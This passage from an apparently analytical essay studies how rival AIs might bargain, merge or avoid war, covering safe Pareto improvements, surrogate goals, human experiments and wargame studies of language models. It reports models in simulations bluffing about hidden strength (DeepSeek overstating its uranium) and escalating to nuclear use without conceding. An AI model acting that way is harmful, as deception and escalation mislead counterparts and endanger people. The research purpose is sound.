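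Programs that can renegotiate would handle this as follows:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If each insists on its own favourite slot, there is no meeting.
2. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. A list works better than a single proposal, because two programs that each proposed one outcome might choose different ones.
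3. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one person without hurting the other. If the lists do not overlap, the programs follow their original instructions.

Each program's list can depend on the other program. Suppose the second program would accept an outcome that gives the first person more than 1 and the second person less than 1. If the first program also listed the third slot, the two programs might choose that slot, and the first person would get less than they could have. The first program should therefore offer the third slot only to rivals that would not accept something better for the first person.

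Each person's worst efficient outcome is worth 1 to them. If the programs would otherwise fail to agree, the first can safely add to its list every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and the first person at least 1. The second person could have had 1 by giving in, so this addition does not reward the second program for bargaining harder. If the second program does the same, the lists overlap at the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, each party is willing to make this addition and then gets at least its worst efficient payoff. They also showed that no higher payoff can be guaranteed, because a party that expects its rival to yield may refuse to offer more.

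In the demand game with D at 9.5, a clash would leave each AI with −9.5. If each could surrender the whole prize and get 0, the guarantee would also be 0. The AIs might leave the prize unused, but they would not fight. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, draws the same conclusion for mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, their programs avoid annihilation.

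That condition matters a lot for mergers. In the running example, total destruction and total surrender are both worth 0 to an AI that cares only about the resource, so the guarantee adds nothing. The guarantee helps only if an AI would lose something in war that it would keep by surrendering. If a rival could demand everything that war would destroy, surrender might again be as bad as war.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

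- The AIs commit independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first.
- Each can be sure that the other will run the program it submitted.
- Each knows what every outcome is worth to the other.
- Neither expects its rival to bargain harder because it has offered to renegotiate.

The third assumption excludes the private information that makes an efficient merger difficult. Macé and colleagues believe programs that disclose information conditionally could address this problem, but they did not prove it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not need the first assumption, that commitments are simultaneous.

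DiGiovanni identifies a problem with the last assumption. The published program offers its fallback to any rival that uses the same general kind of program, even one that renegotiates very aggressively. Such a rival has little to lose, so the offer encourages rivals to exploit it. The program could instead offer the fallback only if the rival does not bargain harder, but DiGiovanni had not yet formally confirmed that this works.

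### Keeping a safety net from encouraging higher demands

A fallback can backfire if the AIs consider it when choosing their demands. With D at 9.5, each AI demands 0.6 only 1 per cent of the time and expects 0.499. Suppose they agree on a fallback that leaves both with 0 after a clash. If they then play the equilibrium for D = 0, each raises the frequency of that demand to 20 per cent and expects 0.48. The fallback makes both worse off because clashes become 400 times as common. If they had still demanded 0.6 only 1 per cent of the time, each would have expected almost exactly 0.5.

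DiGiovanni proposes two conditions, either of which might prevent this. The first is that an AI makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins the arrangement. The second is that it makes the demand it would have chosen if it had known in advance that the rival would not join. An AI that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded 50 per cent without the prospect of a safety net, meets the first condition but not the second. In the demand game, the first condition does not keep clashes rare, because both AIs can raise their demands in advance. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second is necessary in general.

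A surrogate goal might achieve this by giving an AI something else for its rival to threaten. A could build a successor that dislikes some harmless event slightly more than it dislikes the damage B might do. B would then threaten to cause the event, and the successor would bargain as carefully as before. If B carried out the threat, nothing that A originally cared about would be lost. However, A may have to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other commitments. Otherwise, A could choose its demands recklessly, knowing that its successor would suffer instead.

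Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, take a different approach, which improves every outcome in a way that leaves the incentives unchanged. The parties play a token game, in which their moves are just symbols, and commit in advance to real actions that depend on the result. Their example is based on Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve:

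| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same incentives to dare or swerve as before. The improvement is possible because the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede in the original game. In the token game, if the first player dares and the second swerves, the second concedes in reality and the first transfers 3 to it. If both dare, they hold a lottery and fight for real with probability 5/12.

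The players do not have to agree on who would have won the original game. Agreement could be hard to reach, because each might expect the other to swerve and would have a reason to misstate its expectations. The players also do not have to read each other's programs. The token games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) need only commitments that someone can check afterwards, as a court checks whether the parties have kept a contract.

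This method does not work for the demand game if the AIs are on their own. The game's peaceful outcomes already use the whole prize, so changing one of them cannot benefit anyone unless someone else loses. An improvement that kept the incentives the same would have to leave those outcomes unchanged, and then it could not change the payoffs from war either.

An outsider can remove this obstacle. Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that an improvement is possible in almost any game where the total payoff varies, if the players can sell an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the result of the token game. With D at 9.5, the AIs could agree that if both make high demands, they will split the prize evenly and each pay the outsider 10 units. Each would end up with −9.5, the same as after a war, so each would be just as cautious about its demands. An outsider who expected a clash in 0.01 per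 cent of cases would pay up to 0.002 for this contract. The AIs could share the proceeds, and a clash would no longer destroy anything. But the outsider would have to collect 20 units from two superintelligences that had just failed to agree.

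## Comparing the calculation with experiments

The calculations assume that every party works out its expected payoff exactly and acts on it. People often do neither, and the same may be true of language models. Experiments with both can show whether reluctant parties join when the alternative is worse, and how well the rule that is best in theory works once they have joined.

### Choosing a rule before and after learning one's value

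Hoffmann and Renes (2016), in *Flip a coin or vote*, studied 150 people, mostly students at the University of Mannheim. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that would pay each member a private amount, which could be negative. In the main version, each member's value was equally likely to be −€3, −€1, €1 or €3. Another version replaced the €3 with €7, and a third replaced the −€3 with −€7. The groups could make the decision under four rules:

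- **AGV:** members report their values, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. Transfers reward honest reports.
- **Majority vote:** the project goes ahead if at least two members vote for it.
- **Status quo:** the project never goes ahead.
- **Coin flip:** the project goes ahead half the time, whatever the members want.

In each of 18 rounds, everyone chose between two of these rules, and the computer applied the choice of one randomly selected member. People chose before learning their own value in the first 12 rounds and after learning it in the last six. Everyone started with €9, and the result of one random round changed how much they took home.

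The status quo resembles coexistence, because someone who would lose from the project can choose the status quo and stay safe. The coin flip is more like a war with even odds that destroys nothing. The next table pools the three versions above and shows how often the 132 people in them chose AGV over each alternative (the other 18 took part in a follow-up session).

| Alternative to AGV | Before learning own value | After learning it is positive | After learning it is negative |
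|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 78% | 90% | 7% |
| Coin flip | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 49% | 60% | 64% |

Before people knew their values (the ex ante stage), most preferred AGV to the status quo. Once they knew (the interim stage), only 5 of the 69 people with negative values did. The same people took part in both stages, within an hour or so of play. Hoffmann and Renes found no sign that concern for the group influenced these choices.

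A right to refuse would have stopped most groups from using AGV. On average, seven in eight groups have at least one member with a negative value, and nearly all such members would have insisted on the status quo. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that parties who expect to lose will refuse if refusing is safe, and the experiment supports that assumption.

### Replacing a safe alternative with a risky one

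When the alternative was a coin flip, 80 per cent of people with negative values chose AGV, compared with 7 per cent when the alternative was the status quo. They still disliked the project but could no longer be sure of stopping it, and AGV gave them some influence. This agrees with the earlier result that the prospect of a war with even odds can make an efficient merger acceptable, even if the war would destroy nothing.

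In theory, everyone should have preferred AGV to the coin flip. In the main version, for example, a person with a value of −€3 could expect to lose €0.69 under AGV and €1.50 with the coin. About one person in five chose the coin anyway. If two parties each accepted an efficient merger as often as these people chose AGV over the coin, both would accept 62 per cent of the time.

People seem more likely to choose AGV when they can expect to gain more from it. Hoffmann and Renes calculated what each type should expect from each rule. Of the people who could expect AGV to be worth at least €0.80 more than the coin, 91 per cent chose it, compared with 73 per cent of those who could expect less than €0.40 more. The groups are small and combine different versions of the game, but the pattern suggests that barely satisfying the participation constraint is not enough in practice. The 18 per cent chance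 of destruction calculated earlier leaves A's critical type indifferent, so if A is that type and makes mistakes like these, it would often refuse.

Mistakes in this experiment typically cost less than a euro on average. People might think harder if a mistake could destroy everything they had, so the share who chose the coin is weak evidence of how often anyone would choose mutual destruction. The experiment also didn't test whether a threat is credible, because a computer flipped the coin and had nothing to gain by not flipping it.

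### Using AGV in practice

AGV worked less well than the theory predicts because many people did not report honestly. About 30 per cent of reports were false, even though the instructions explained that honesty would maximize a person's expected payoff if the others were honest too.

Some people overstated or understated their values, perhaps to get their way or to avoid a transfer. The most damaging errors were reports with the wrong sign. In the main version, where people chose a rule before learning their values, those with negative values later reported positive ones in 14 of 90 cases, while those with positive values reported negative ones in only 1 of 93. Someone who would lose from the project gains nothing by making it more likely, and Hoffmann and Renes could not explain the pattern. In the follow-up session, they used values that were harder to confuse, and wrong signs became less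 common but did not disappear.

Voting caused much less trouble. People voted in line with their interests 89 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on their value and the version of the game. The next table compares the average gain to a group, in euros, if everyone followed the theory with the gain implied by people's actual behaviour.

| Possible values | AGV in theory | AGV in practice | Majority vote in theory | Majority vote in practice |
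|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

AGV lost between 12 and 32 per cent of its value, and in the main version it did worse than a majority vote. People seem to have noticed this when choosing between the two before learning their values, as only 36 per cent chose AGV over voting in the main version, but 70 per cent did in the version with −€7, where AGV had its largest practical advantage.

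Two AIs picking a merger mechanism would face a similar choice. In the running example, AGV would lose its advantage over a fixed price of 1/2 if false reports reduced its value by just over 6 per cent. A superintelligence is unlikely to confuse a gain with a loss, but it would only report correctly under AGV if it also expected its rival to be honest and the mechanism used the right beliefs. With a fixed price, it only has to know whether it wants to trade.

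### Flipping a coin instead of fighting

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, studied pairs of people who could fight each other, unlike Hoffmann and Renes's subjects. Each pair competed for a prize that they could not divide, and competing was costly. Before the contest, they could agree to flip a fair coin for the prize instead and avoid those costs.

A simple contest shows why strength matters. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the sides are equally strong, each does best to spend a quarter of the prize's value, so its expected gain from fighting is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of the prize. Both accept the coin flip because it gives each an expected 1/2.

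If the stronger side's effort counts three times as much, each side spends 3/16 of the prize and the stronger side wins three quarters of the time. It expects 3/4 − 3/16 = 9/16 from fighting, slightly more than the 1/2 it expects from the coin. The fight also uses up only 3/8 of the prize instead of 1/2, so settling saves less.

Kimbrough and colleagues' model also predicts that sides of similar strength will settle and very unequal ones will fight. In the experiment, the coin prevented only some of the conflicts between people of similar strength. It also reduced conflict between very unequal people, even though the model predicts that the stronger side would refuse it.

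Contrary to the theory, some pairs fought when settling would have been better for both, so AIs might also fail to reach a mutually beneficial settlement. The unexpected peace between unequal people is less reassuring than it looks, because it required stronger people to give up an advantage, which an AI that maximises its own payoff would not do.

Such an AI might still accept a lottery with different odds. In the example above, a lottery that the stronger side wins three quarters of the time gives it 3/4 instead of 9/16, and gives the weaker side 1/4 instead of 1/16. The fair coin fails because its odds don't reflect the difference in strength.

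### Language models that could choose peace

Language models have played many simulated conflicts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, the agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for an agent was to attack alone, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing while a rival attacked.

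The agents played 80 games of each of four versions. Every game could last up to ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one version. The amount of war differed greatly between versions.

| Version | Games ending in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, known length | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents that could exchange messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

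In a single period of this game, an agent did better by attacking, regardless of what its rival did. The game resembles a rivalry in which the first to strike wins, so these results do not show that models would choose mutual destruction.

A standard argument applies to the games with a known length. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last period, so nobody can expect a reward for holding back in the one before, and so on back to the first. A merger carried out in steps could have the same weakness if both AIs knew which step was last and either could gain by keeping its weapons at that step.

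Messages reduced war even though the agents could break any promise. Fearon argued that such messages do little to prevent war when each side wants to exaggerate its hidden strength, but these agents had none. They only needed to convince each other that both would hold back, an outcome both preferred to attacking each other.

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) added hidden information and formal peace offers. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches on a small board where each side's stock of uranium was secret. A model won by destroying the other's base, and if both launched a nuclear weapon on the same turn, both lost. Models accepted 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums demanding surrender. A nuclear launch by one side decided 46 of the 54 matches.

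The scoring explains much of this. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1, and defeat or mutual destruction 0. The two models' combined score was therefore 3 if one of them won but only 2 if they made peace, whereas fighting a real war usually reduces the total. Two equally matched models could expect about 1.5 points each by fighting on and 1 by making peace, so refusing was sensible whenever a model's estimated chance of winning was above a third.

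Mutual destruction never happened in these matches, but that is weak evidence of restraint. That outcome scored the same as an ordinary defeat, and it required both models to be ready and launch on the same turn without seeing each other's preparations. Ricci attributed its absence mainly to these rules.

The one successful peace offer involved a bluff about hidden strength. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch, but it had 24. GLM, which had only 11, judged the threat credible and accepted the draw, much as the theory predicts for the weaker side. DeepSeek gained a point from the draw, but it was so close to being able to launch that it might have won all 3 points by waiting.

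### Whether greater danger makes models more careful

A merger made under threat of war depends on the AIs becoming more accommodating as the danger rises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found little sign of this in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

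The models could choose actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. None chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents built into the simulation turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser attacks into it. Opponents backed down only 25 per cent of the time after nuclear threats or attacks.

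*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older wargame with a similar result. In it, five models chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But the behaviour makes sense for a player that is about to lose and considers defeat as bad as destruction, because the risk of destruction gives it no reason to hold back.

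Payne's games did not offer the models anything like a merger. The conciliatory actions were concessions that one side made with no guarantee of getting anything in return. A model could therefore refuse to make any of them and still accept a binding deal that left both sides better off.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by asking for one decision at a time. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them more often, from about 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

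GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and behaved very differently in them. If it had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn of Payne's simulation, it would use them at least once in about 27 per cent of games of average length, well below the 64 per cent that Payne observed. The opponent, the history of the crisis or the way the simulation presented the choices must have made a difference. A model's answer to a single question about a merger could be just as poor a guide to how it would negotiate one.

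Jensen and colleagues also made the escalation scenarios sound more dangerous by adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. It did not fall significantly for any model.

This tests the effect of danger on bargaining only indirectly, because the added sentences also drew attention to the nuclear option and the danger came from the crisis itself, not from refusing a deal. Wording can also affect cooperation in less extreme settings. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. Eight models cooperated 87 per cent of the time in English, but priming them to think about coercion halved the rate.

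In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers, and the models often proposed a conditional agreement instead. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. Some apparent refusals may therefore be objections to the terms on offer.

### Playing a role and changing one's mind

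A language model loses nothing when a simulated country is destroyed. Researchers can give destruction a low score or describe it as a catastrophe, but this affects the model's choices only if the model gives weight to the score or description. The model may instead try to predict what a character would do. Payne's instructions described one side's leader as unpredictable, and Gemini repeatedly cited a reputation for unpredictability to explain its moves. In Jensen and colleagues' follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Such answers may be better evidence of how the model understands a leader or a country than of what it would do to protect its own goals.

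The theory also assumes that an AI of a given type makes the same choice each time, unless it is indifferent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model the same escalation questions five times, and all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something else in others.

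Some of this variation came from how Jensen and colleagues ran the models. They used a setting that lets a model give different answers to the same question, and they shuffled the order of the options. The variation therefore doesn't prove that the models lack stable goals, but it makes it hard to identify a critical type, since the same model may join in one run and refuse in the next.

A few successful tests cannot rule out rare refusals. A model that refused a merger 2 per cent of the time would still accept in all five runs about 90 per cent of the time. Researchers would need far more runs to detect rare refusals, and even those runs would not cover a situation the model had never encountered.

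### Reaching agreement and finding good terms

Models agree much more readily in ordinary business negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply-chain bargaining between parties with private information. The models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, close to the 100 per cent predicted for fully rational parties. They also secured 95.4 per cent of the available gain before counting the cost of delay.

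However, the models took almost three rounds on average to agree, while rational parties would have needed 1.25. After allowing for this delay, the models kept only 66.2 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 96.4 per cent for rational parties. If the balance of power between AIs were shifting quickly, a slow agreement might come too late.

An agreement can also leave a lot of value unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) compares models on 160 negotiation tasks and checks whether they could have improved a deal for one side without hurting the other. Claude came close to an efficient agreement 21.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5 per cent of the time. Each reached an agreement that was both efficient and reasonably fair in about 8 per cent of cases. An equal split of the resource in the running example can leave value unclaimed in the same way.

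More capable models might close much of this gap. In the supply-chain study, they captured more of the possible gain and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. If that trend continues, superintelligences will be better at finding efficient mergers and at recognising when refusing is better.
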